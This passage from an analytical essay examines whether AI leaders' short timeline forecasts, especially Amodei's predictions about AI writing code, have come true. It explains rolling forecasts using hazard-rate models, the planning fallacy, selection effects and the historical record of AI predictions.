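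If "contributions" are roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic reached 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast. In autumn 2025, Redwood guessed it would take 9 to 15 months, which was much closer than Amodei's estimate, though perhaps a little early.

The delay was this short only at the company where the forecast had the best chance. Anthropic makes Claude Code, and its engineers can use new models before customers get them. Elsewhere the shares are mostly lower. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collected these figures from other companies in 2026:

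| Company | AI's share of code | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | AI-generated code |
| Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects |
| Airbnb | 60% | Code written by AI |
| Snap | Over 65% | New code |
| Robinhood | About 50% | New code, by its chief executive's estimate |
| Compass | 30–40% | New code |
| Chime | 84% | Shipped code written with AI assistance |

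Thubron warned that the numbers are not always comparable, because some refer to new code and others to shipped code or to work done with AI assistance. Microsoft's figure is also old, since its chief executive gave a similar one in April 2025. Google offers the most useful comparison because it has reported its share three times: 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in late 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. AI was therefore generating about half the code at Google around the time the forecast came due. At Chime, a financial technology company, the share rose from 29 percent to 84 percent in four months. So a jump that large was possible within the forecast's three to six months, but this one came after the deadline and at a single company rather than across the industry.

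### What a share of code measures

AI's share of the code does not show how much more software people produce. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand. If the programmers still write 100 lines and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90 percent and the team produces ten times as much code as before. If they instead write 10 lines and AI writes 90, AI's share is also 90 percent, but the total has not changed.

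More lines of code also don't necessarily mean more useful work. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one participant graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines was not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of code, and probably what Amodei had meant. Counting lines can show whether Amodei's forecast came true, but it is a poor guide to how much of an engineer's job AI can do.

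Redwood Research guessed that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, mainly because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a gain of less than four times would be surprising. But well-written code can still have little value. For example, an engineer might have AI build a web page for viewing an experiment's results, even though nobody would have spent a day building it by hand.

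Anthropic's later figures are consistent with both views. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with its newest model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

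There is good reason to discount such answers. Patel reminded Amodei of a study from the previous year in which experienced developers worked on software they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but according to Patel they got about 20 percent less done. The study shows that developers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, but it tested the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how much today's tools help.

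Amodei's own estimates seem to conflict. In October 2025, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, he said that teams were roughly ten times as productive. In February 2026 he told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, and maybe 5 percent six months earlier. The two estimates can both be right only if they measure different things, such as how fast a team produces code and how fast the company makes progress overall. Amodei mentioned the rule that connects them, which is called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

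overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose writing code takes up 20 percent of the time needed to build a new model, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project then goes only about 22 percent faster, because 1 / (0.8 + 0.02) is about 1.22. Even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be 25 percent. The 20 percent is an invented figure, but with any similar one, further gains have to come from the other parts of the job once AI writes most of the code.

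The figures in the listing documents are harder to reconcile. Business Standard reported that the volume of code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote only 90 percent of that volume, the remaining tenth would still be four and a half times what an engineer produced in 2024. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic also reports that its engineers spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Either Anthropic counts contributions by number instead of volume, or Claude's share of the volume is well above 90 percent. For engineers to write no more by hand than they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent. In that case, AI was writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by the autumn of 2026, about six months after the date Amodei had called possible.

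### The Davos forecast

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a much stronger claim about programming. According to an unofficial transcript, Versolexis' *The Day After AGI*, he said "I think, I don't know, we might be 6 to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end", meaning the whole job from the request to working software. He hedged both the date and how much of the work the model would do. The forecast window runs from July 2026 to January 2027.

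His evidence was that some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and instead edited what the model wrote. Hassabis, who shared the stage, agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than much of natural science, partly because their output can be verified.

A few weeks later, in the interview with Patel, Amodei complained that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts about code. He set out a series of steps, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

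- AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90 percent of software engineers' tasks end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all of the tasks that software engineers have today.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

He called the first step "a very weak criterion" and thought that even after the fourth, engineers could find new work at a higher level, such as managing AI systems. The Davos forecast falls around the third and fourth steps, but its exact place is unclear because "most" could mean 90 percent of the tasks or only 51 percent.

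In the same interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", or between February 2027 and February 2028. That range begins about when the Davos window ends. The two forecasts need not contradict each other, because he was much more confident in February, when the only exception he allowed was for events that nobody could foresee. A person can think that something *might* happen within a year and be nearly certain only that it will happen within two. But if the Davos date passes and AI still can't do end-to-end coding, Amodei can point to the February forecast.

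### One rolling forecast or three claims

A skeptic can treat Amodei's statements as one rolling forecast that AI is about to take over programming. In March 2025, he put the date for AI writing "essentially all" code at March 2026. Ten months later, he put the date for AI doing most or all of an engineer's job between July 2026 and January 2027. If these are the same event, the date moved back four to ten months in ten months, a slip rate of 0.4 to 1.0. At a rate of 1.0, the date moves back as fast as time passes, so the forecast is rolling in the strict sense. Many people who heard both statements probably took each to mean that programmers had about a year left.

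The best argument on the other side is in the March 2025 transcript, where Amodei listed design, security and the fit with other people's code as work that programmers would still have to do. At Davos he forecast that AI would take over most or all of that work too. He had distinguished writing code from doing the whole job before any deadline passed, so he can't have invented the distinction to excuse a miss. The quantity he forecast also changed greatly, with Claude's share of Anthropic's code rising from a few percent to more than 90 percent in about a year and a half. By contrast, a forecast can be postponed for years while the thing it describes barely changes.

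The second reading is better. Amodei made three increasingly strong claims, covering 90 percent of code, essentially all code, and the whole job. The first came true late at Anthropic but, on the available figures, has not come true across the industry. The second, which he stated as a possibility, may have come true at Anthropic about six months late. The third is still open.

That reading does not answer the skeptic's main objection, that Amodei's short dates are unreliable. He was wrong by a factor of three or four about his own company, about which he had better information than almost anyone. He also said the forecast had come true about a year before Anthropic published a figure that supported it. The slip rate doesn't capture this kind of failure, because a forecaster who says a forecast came true never has to move its date.

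### Where the Davos forecast stands in December 2026

The period covered by the Davos forecast has several weeks left. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers still had to give Claude the goal of a task but no longer the method. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which the company estimated would normally have taken two to three days.

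The 76 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. It also means that about a quarter of those sessions did not clearly succeed without corrections. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. The company also reported that Claude was far behind skilled people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

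Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that people still led the development of Anthropic's models as of November. The company told investors that it might imminently reach what its own safety policy defines as drastically accelerated progress due to AI. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on its current ones. The statement is another prediction of a short wait with no date, and it should not count as evidence that the Davos forecast has already come true.

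Anthropic's hiring is also inconclusive. Infobae reported that the company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. But not all of them are engineers, and Amodei had said that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code may need more engineers.

The Davos forecast may already be true at Anthropic if "most" means more than half of engineering tasks, with people still setting the goals and reviewing the results. Since they do that work, "all" is not true even there. The forecast looks weaker for software engineers in general, because many companies report that AI writes only a third to two-thirds of their code, and writing code is easier to hand over than the rest of the job.

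## Why the stated wait stays short

A person who keeps saying "six months" may be right each time. Some events are equally likely to happen on any day, so the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. If an advance in AI depends on an idea that could occur to a researcher at any time, an honest forecaster would give the same estimate each time.

### A constant chance of success

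The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. When the hazard rate is constant, the chance that a time t passes without the event is

exp(−λt)

The median wait, the time within which the event has an even chance of happening, is 0.69/λ however long people have already waited. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose age is no help in predicting when it will decay. A forecast of such an event has a slip rate of exactly 1, so it is a rolling forecast even though the forecaster has the odds right every time.

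This defense gets weaker with each repetition. If the median wait is six months, each half-year has a one in two chance of passing without the event. The chance of eighteen months without it is 1 in 8, which is fairly ordinary bad luck, but the chance of three years without it is 1 in 64. Forecasts of a longer wait are harder to discredit. If the median wait is two years, three years will pass without the event about 35 percent of the time. The defense is therefore much more plausible from someone who has said "two years" twice than from someone who has said "six months" since 2023.

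### Learning from the delay

The argument so far applies to a forecaster who knows the rate λ, but nobody knows λ for AGI. If a forecaster is unsure of the rate, each month without AGI is evidence that the rate is low.

A common way to describe uncertainty about a rate is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b. It roughly represents the opinion of someone who has watched for b years and seen the event a times. After a further time t without the event, the forecaster multiplies the weight of each possible λ by exp(−λt), which is how likely the delay was at that λ. High rates lose most of their weight. The result is another gamma distribution with the same a, but with b + t in place of b. Averaging over it gives the chance that a further time s passes without the event:

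((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a

The median remaining wait is the value of s that makes this one half:

median remaining wait = (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1)

With a = 1 and b = half a year, the median wait starts at six months and grows to three and a half years after three years without the event. Each year of delay adds a year to the median wait, so the forecast date moves two years later. In general, the date moves 2^(1/a) years later for each year of delay, which is always more than one year.

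The forecasters in this table all start with a median wait of six months. They differ only in how sure they are of the rate.

| How sure of the rate | Chance of three years without the event | Median wait after those three years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 64 | 6 months |
| Fairly sure (a = 10, b ≈ 7 years) | 1 in 36 | Just under 9 months |
| Very unsure (a = 1, b = 6 months) | 1 in 7 | 3.5 years |

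The forecaster in the middle row hardly changes the wait, but needs a good reason to be so confident, such as ten past events in seven years. AGI has never arrived, so its forecasters have no such record and should be closer to the bottom row.

Tom Davidson built a similar model for Open Philanthropy in 2021, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains it. Davidson treats each year as a trial that might produce AGI, and his "virtual successes" correspond to *a*. Suppose the chance for next year starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failed years, a forecaster who assumes one virtual success lowers it to 1 in 200, but a forecaster who assumes ten lowers it only to 1 in 110. Davidson used one virtual success for most of his report.

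Ord gets a similar result by assuming instead that every rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely. The median remaining wait then eventually equals the time that has already passed. But he adds that if the forecaster is certain the rate lies above some minimum, the wait grows for a while and then levels off. Someone who feels sure that AGI can't be slow to arrive will therefore end up predicting the same wait, however long AGI is delayed.

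An honest learner's predicted date keeps moving later, which is consistent with the rule that good revisions should go in both directions. On any day the event might also happen and cut the wait to zero, and we see a long run of postponements only when it doesn't.

When a stated wait stays short for years, the forecaster has either seen fresh evidence of progress or failed to learn from the delay. In April 2024, Musk's earlier date for AI smarter than people was about 20 months away. If that was his median and he had learned only from the delay, with a = 1, his wait in September 2026 would have been 49 months, but he gave about 15. To justify that, new evidence would have to be strong enough to cut the wait by more than two-thirds.

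### When fresh evidence is enough

Good measurements of AI could matter far more than the bare fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Ord draws a comparison with human lifespans, where we have records of millions of deaths, so learning that one more person has survived to 60 barely changes our estimate of the death rate. Davidson's model ignores how close current systems are to AGI, which Epoch AI lists as a weakness. In 2022 this made the model's near-term chances of AGI look too high, because systems were nowhere near it. Their abilities have grown a great deal since, so the same omission could now make the chances too low.

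But evidence supports a renewed short forecast only if it is new to the forecaster. Suppose that in 2024 someone predicted AGI within two years because they expected models to improve quickly. The forecast already assumed quick improvement, so if models improve as expected and AGI still doesn't arrive, the forecaster has learned that AGI was further away than it looked. Predicting another two years is justified only if progress was faster than expected or researchers found that less work remains than they thought. Kokotajlo's revisions come closest to this standard, since he publishes the measurements that lead him to change his date.

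A forecaster could also argue that the hazard rate is rising, because companies spend more on AI every year. Ord shows that even if the rate rises in proportion to time, or to a high power of time, uncertainty about its size still makes the expected wait grow as time passes without a breakthrough. The effect disappears only when the rate rises exponentially or faster.

Computing power for AI has grown roughly exponentially, but the yearly chance of AGI need not have grown with it. In one version of Davidson's model, each 1 percent increase in the computing power of the largest AI system has the same chance of producing AGI. If computing power grows by a steady percentage, these increases come at a steady pace, and the yearly chance stays constant. Someone who says that more computing power justifies a constant short wait must explain why each doubling is more likely to produce AGI than the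 one before.

### The planning fallacy

The hazard model suits a discovery, but much of the work on AI is more like construction. Engineers know roughly what they have to build, and the wait should shrink as they build it. People still tend to finish later than they expect. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy, in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

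*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested how well 37 psychology students could predict when they would finish their honors theses. Each student gave the most accurate date they could, and the course coordinator recorded when the thesis came in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they had predicted. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted when the records ended two semesters later. The students had also given a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

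Another of their experiments suggests why experience doesn't correct this. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 percent about what might go wrong and 1 percent about past problems. When the researchers asked about earlier projects that had run late, the students blamed temporary and unusual causes more often for their own lateness than for a friend's.

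Buehler and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Of the students who simply made a prediction, 29 percent finished by the date they predicted. Among those who first recalled past assignments, 38 percent did, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen. In that group, 60 percent finished by their predicted date, and the average bias almost vanished. However, the typical error stayed at about two days, because more students now predicted too late a date.

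The bias extends beyond students. *Backward planning*, a later paper on how people predict completion times, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Still, people know how to do most of these tasks, and nobody has built AGI. The bias may well be larger for AGI, but we can't tell from a thesis how much larger.

The planning fallacy also doesn't easily explain a wait that never shrinks. The students took 1.64 times as long as they predicted. If someone made that same error in a new forecast every day, the predicted wait would always be 61 percent of the true one. It would shrink as the work proceeded, with a slip rate of 1 − 1/1.64, or about 0.4. Someone who took four times as long as predicted, about as late as Amodei's forecast about 90 percent of code, would have a slip rate of 0.75. Musk's early forecasts of self-driving, which slipped at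 0.63, fit this pattern. His later ones slipped at 1, which would require the remaining work to grow as fast as Tesla finished it.

### From demonstration to product

The remaining work can seem to grow in this way when a forecaster mistakes a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the problem to Patel in October 2025. Carnegie Mellon University had shown a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly. He thought the technology was very close, but Waymo did not offer fully autonomous rides in San Francisco until 2022.

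Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A success rate of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. He thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or about one every two years. At that pace, a demonstration with one nine would still be seven to ten years away from a product that needs five.

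A spectator can hardly notice this work. The second nine removes nine failures from every hundred rides, while the third removes fewer than one. Someone who takes a single ride will probably see no failure at any of these levels of reliability, so they may naturally think that only some polishing remains, both now and on another ride two years later.

If this is the main cause of the delays, forecasts of demonstrations and supervised use should come true roughly on time, while forecasts of unsupervised use keep slipping. Tesla's record fits this pattern. Its paid taxi service in Austin started in the month Musk had named, with a safety monitor on board, but his dates for unsupervised private cars have kept moving. AI's share of code was also able to rise within a year or two because engineers checked the code before using it. Two examples don't prove the rule, but anyone who records forecasts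 could easily test it on others by noting whether each forecast allows for human supervision.

AI in general might not repeat the history of self-driving. Mistakes on the road can kill, and Karpathy agreed that many other jobs may be more forgiving. He excluded serious software, where a mistake can expose the private data of millions of people. Patel then objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time teaching cars to recognize what they saw and to have some common sense, which newer models get from their general training. If so, bringing AI to a new job should be more like bringing a driverless taxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

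Karpathy doubted that newer models gain so much common sense without extra work, because they still make many mistakes. That is less convincing now, since both the models and Waymo's service have grown quickly since he said it. But even if Patel is right about common sense, a company that wants to remove the human reviewer still has to show that failures are rare, and establishing a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes a very large number of trials.

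### Money and the choice of what to report

AI companies raise money from people who hope for large returns soon, so their leaders have a reason to give short timelines. Axios argued in 2025 that "in just a few years" is a convenient answer because it is close enough to excite people and far enough away for them to forget the promise. Axios offered this as commentary and didn't test it. The argument also fits a three-year forecast better than a six-month one, because much of the audience will still remember the promise after six months.

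Forecasters can have a motive for giving an early date without it changing their forecast. In another study, Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions, and told others only that the study was about student activities. The two groups were equally optimistic, so people can give dates that are too early without trying to impress anyone. Kokotajlo no longer works for an AI company, and he still expects AGI within a few years.

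If money is the cause, people should give shorter waits in public than they privately believe, and the gap should be widest when they are raising funds. Bets would help reveal this gap, because people who doubt a forecast have a reason not to stake money on it. Musk's silence about Marcus's offer of a million-dollar bet is weak evidence of such doubt, since a busy billionaire may ignore a bet for many reasons. Private forecasts written down before a funding round would be much better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

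The press can produce the same pattern even if no forecaster repeats a claim. Suppose 1,000 people forecast AGI each year, and 20 of them say it will come within a year. If reporters quote only those 20, readers will see the same short wait every year, even though the 20 may be different people each time and the other 980 didn't expect AGI that soon. Reporters can also leave out a forecast's qualifications, as people did when they quoted Amodei's twelve-month forecast about code without the word "may".

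Researchers could separate selection from sincere optimism by following a fixed group of forecasters and recording every answer, including the dull ones. If the group's median predicted wait shrinks while the wait in the headlines doesn't, the press is responsible for the difference. Selection can't explain why Musk's predicted dates moved, but it may explain why they are much better known than those of more cautious people.

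### A target that changes

The wait can also stay the same because the term "AGI" changes meaning. In 2026 R&D World reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said AGI had already arrived. His standard was an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, but he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Around the same time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He used the term for AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though still unevenly.

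Huang's definition brings the date forward by making the target easier. A definition that gets harder can keep the target two years away even as the systems improve. People sometimes have an honest reason to make it harder, because a system that passes an old test may show that the test was a poor one. Chatbots, for example, showed that an hour's conversation is a poor test of general intelligence.

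If an old forecast described the event in any detail, it is easy to check whether the target has moved. It has moved if today's systems meet the original description and the forecaster still says "two years". If they don't meet it, the technology is late. Today's systems arguably meet the description in Amodei's 2023 forecast, so a changed target explains much of his repeated "two or three years". They are not yet "smarter than the smartest human", as Musk predicted, so his series of forecasts needs another explanation.

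### What insiders can see

People in AI companies have a good reply to several of these explanations, which is that they use systems the public hasn't seen and so may have stronger evidence than outsiders can see. Brockman supported his forecast by pointing to an unreleased model, code-named Spud, which he said contained perhaps two years' worth of research.

However, secret models don't stay secret for long. If insiders gave short dates in 2023 and 2024 because of what they had seen, the public has since been able to use most of those systems or their successors. Inside knowledge can therefore support only the newest forecast. It should also be more useful for forecasts about the next few months, when companies release the models they already have, than for forecasts two years ahead, which depend on models that nobody has trained yet.

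Working at an AI company doesn't commit a person to forecasting a short wait, despite the commercial pressure. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4 percent, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI at the time. The estimate was his own view and used none of the company's private information. It required AI to do nearly all valuable work, on a large scale, for no more than roughly the cost of human labor. That is much harder to achieve than the event Brockman described, and the estimate predates most of today's models.

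The students were also insiders, since they knew their own theses best. Their predictions were somewhat informative, as those who predicted a later date tended to finish later, but they were still three weeks too optimistic on average. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked outsiders to predict when other students would finish the computer exercise. The outsiders paid more attention to past delays and possible obstacles, but they overestimated the time needed by 1.7 days on average, while the students had underestimated it by 1.3 days. The outsiders' typical error was no smaller than the students', so someone who assumes that every insider is too optimistic may be just as wrong in the other direction.

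## Whether past misses count against the next forecast

Many people dismiss a new short forecast by pointing to old ones that failed. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Forecasts that a decisive leap in AI is near have mostly failed.
- The new forecast is of the same kind.
- So the new forecast will probably fail too.

Most of us judge a builder who has missed three completion dates this way, and we are usually right. But a string of misses may show only that the forecaster doesn't know when the event will happen, and the event could still be close. Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the leap must be far off, though people who use the argument often conclude this.

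### The record of AGI forecasts

On any definition stricter than Huang's, AGI has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. This failure rate would be 100 percent even if AGI were going to arrive tomorrow. Forecasts of powered flight had the same record in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew. The length of the wait is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but the failure rate adds no further information.

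*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past AI forecasts. It used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the median date from a group of experts. If a person had forecast only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date, so the 95 dates don't all refer to the same event.

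The predicted dates were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) were that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, which is the main evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years off. The two researchers also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The predictions didn't fit the theory, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

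When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, and the rest were not yet due. Most of the 15 dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding dried up. Fifteen failures are weak evidence for a general rule about AI forecasts, and a cluster of predictions at twenty years is poor evidence about six-month forecasts. The 95 are also a small share of all such predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, including survey answers.

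Armstrong and Sotala identified a lack of feedback, which is a better reason to distrust AGI forecasts than the past failures themselves. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback. Sarma and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026, when the field still lacked the resolved forecasts needed to check a forecaster's calibration, which is whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

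A lack of feedback makes forecasts unreliable, but it doesn't bias them toward dates that are too early or too late. The Riemann Hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's own example, illustrates this. They distinguished work that needs only money and effort from work that needs a new idea, and said nobody could predict when the idea for a proof would come. They also took the problem's age as a hint that it probably wasn't about to be solved. It was about 150 years old when they wrote, and if the proof that Zvi reported in November 2026 stands, it was solved 14 years later.

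### A misread spreadsheet

The most quoted finding of the 2012 study, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had used the same data for other work. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry and 33 did not, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts in the study. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

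The "expert authority" entry seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument or built a model therefore counted as a non-expert. The non-experts included Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, and the experts included the journalist Brad Darrach. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because the database contained several of their predictions.

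Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the kind of person making the prediction:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal in these figures, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The new table also can't show which group was more accurate, because every predicted date that had passed was wrong.

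AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) now marks the finding about experts as in doubt, but other researchers still repeat it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, cites it as evidence that AI forecasters have an underwhelming track record. The correction does not affect the cluster around twenty years, because that comes from counting all 95 predictions together, regardless of who the experts were.

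### What the early optimists predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found that the overoptimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If we treat these as the same event, his predicted date moved 16 years later in eight years, a slip rate of 2.

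Two of the most famous failed forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. One is Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. It comes from a passage about the division of labor, where he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some unstructured problem-solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, although the sentence was wrong as written.

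The other is the closest thing in the early record to a "six months away" claim. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article was by Darrach, the journalist who was counted as an expert because of the misread spreadsheet, and it contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so he was already optimistic, though the magazine exaggerated how much.

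Many computer scientists disagreed with the optimists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collected forecasts include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

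An early wave of optimism about human-level AI was followed by about two decades in which such forecasts were rare, so researchers have not been promising it every few years since the 1950s. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in such a sample, and that warning applies to the twenty-year cluster too.

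### Milestones that arrived early

People remember optimists' missed dates because they are easy to mock. When something arrives earlier than forecasters expected, the news is about the achievement, and few readers look up who had called it unlikely.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast AI, climate technology and several kinds of catastrophe. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

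| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The Olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, since events with a probability of 2.3 percent sometimes happen. It favors the experts' number over theirs by less than four to one. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss as bad luck, but they aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them. The forecasters didn't underestimate every technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the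 true figure was 0.01 million.

The institute's expert panel made a similar mistake three years later. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

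The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. A score of 14 percent is about two problems and 33 percent is five, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was off by three problems. Earlier models had also solved three problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still too low, but the miss isn't evidence that AI progressed five times as fast as experts believed.

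Older surveys contain errors in both directions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later and judged that AI had managed ten, close to the roughly nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. But many of the individual forecasts were wrong. By Levermore's table, the researchers had given eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved by then, and AI had managed four of them. The other six successes came early. They included writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as people do and answering open-ended questions, all of which had a median date of 2026. AI still couldn't beat people at the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had expected by about 2020, or fold laundry as well as people can.

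Levermore also found that the researchers' forecasts would have been less accurate if they had multiplied every waiting time by 1.5, or if they had divided it by 1.5. His judgments were partly subjective, and he thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15. On this evidence, the researchers had no general bias to correct, although they underrated progress in text and code and overrated it in games and robotics.

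The newest test involved people who might seem most likely to exaggerate. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers forecast that year's progress, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts compared with the results as follows:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
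|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
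| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

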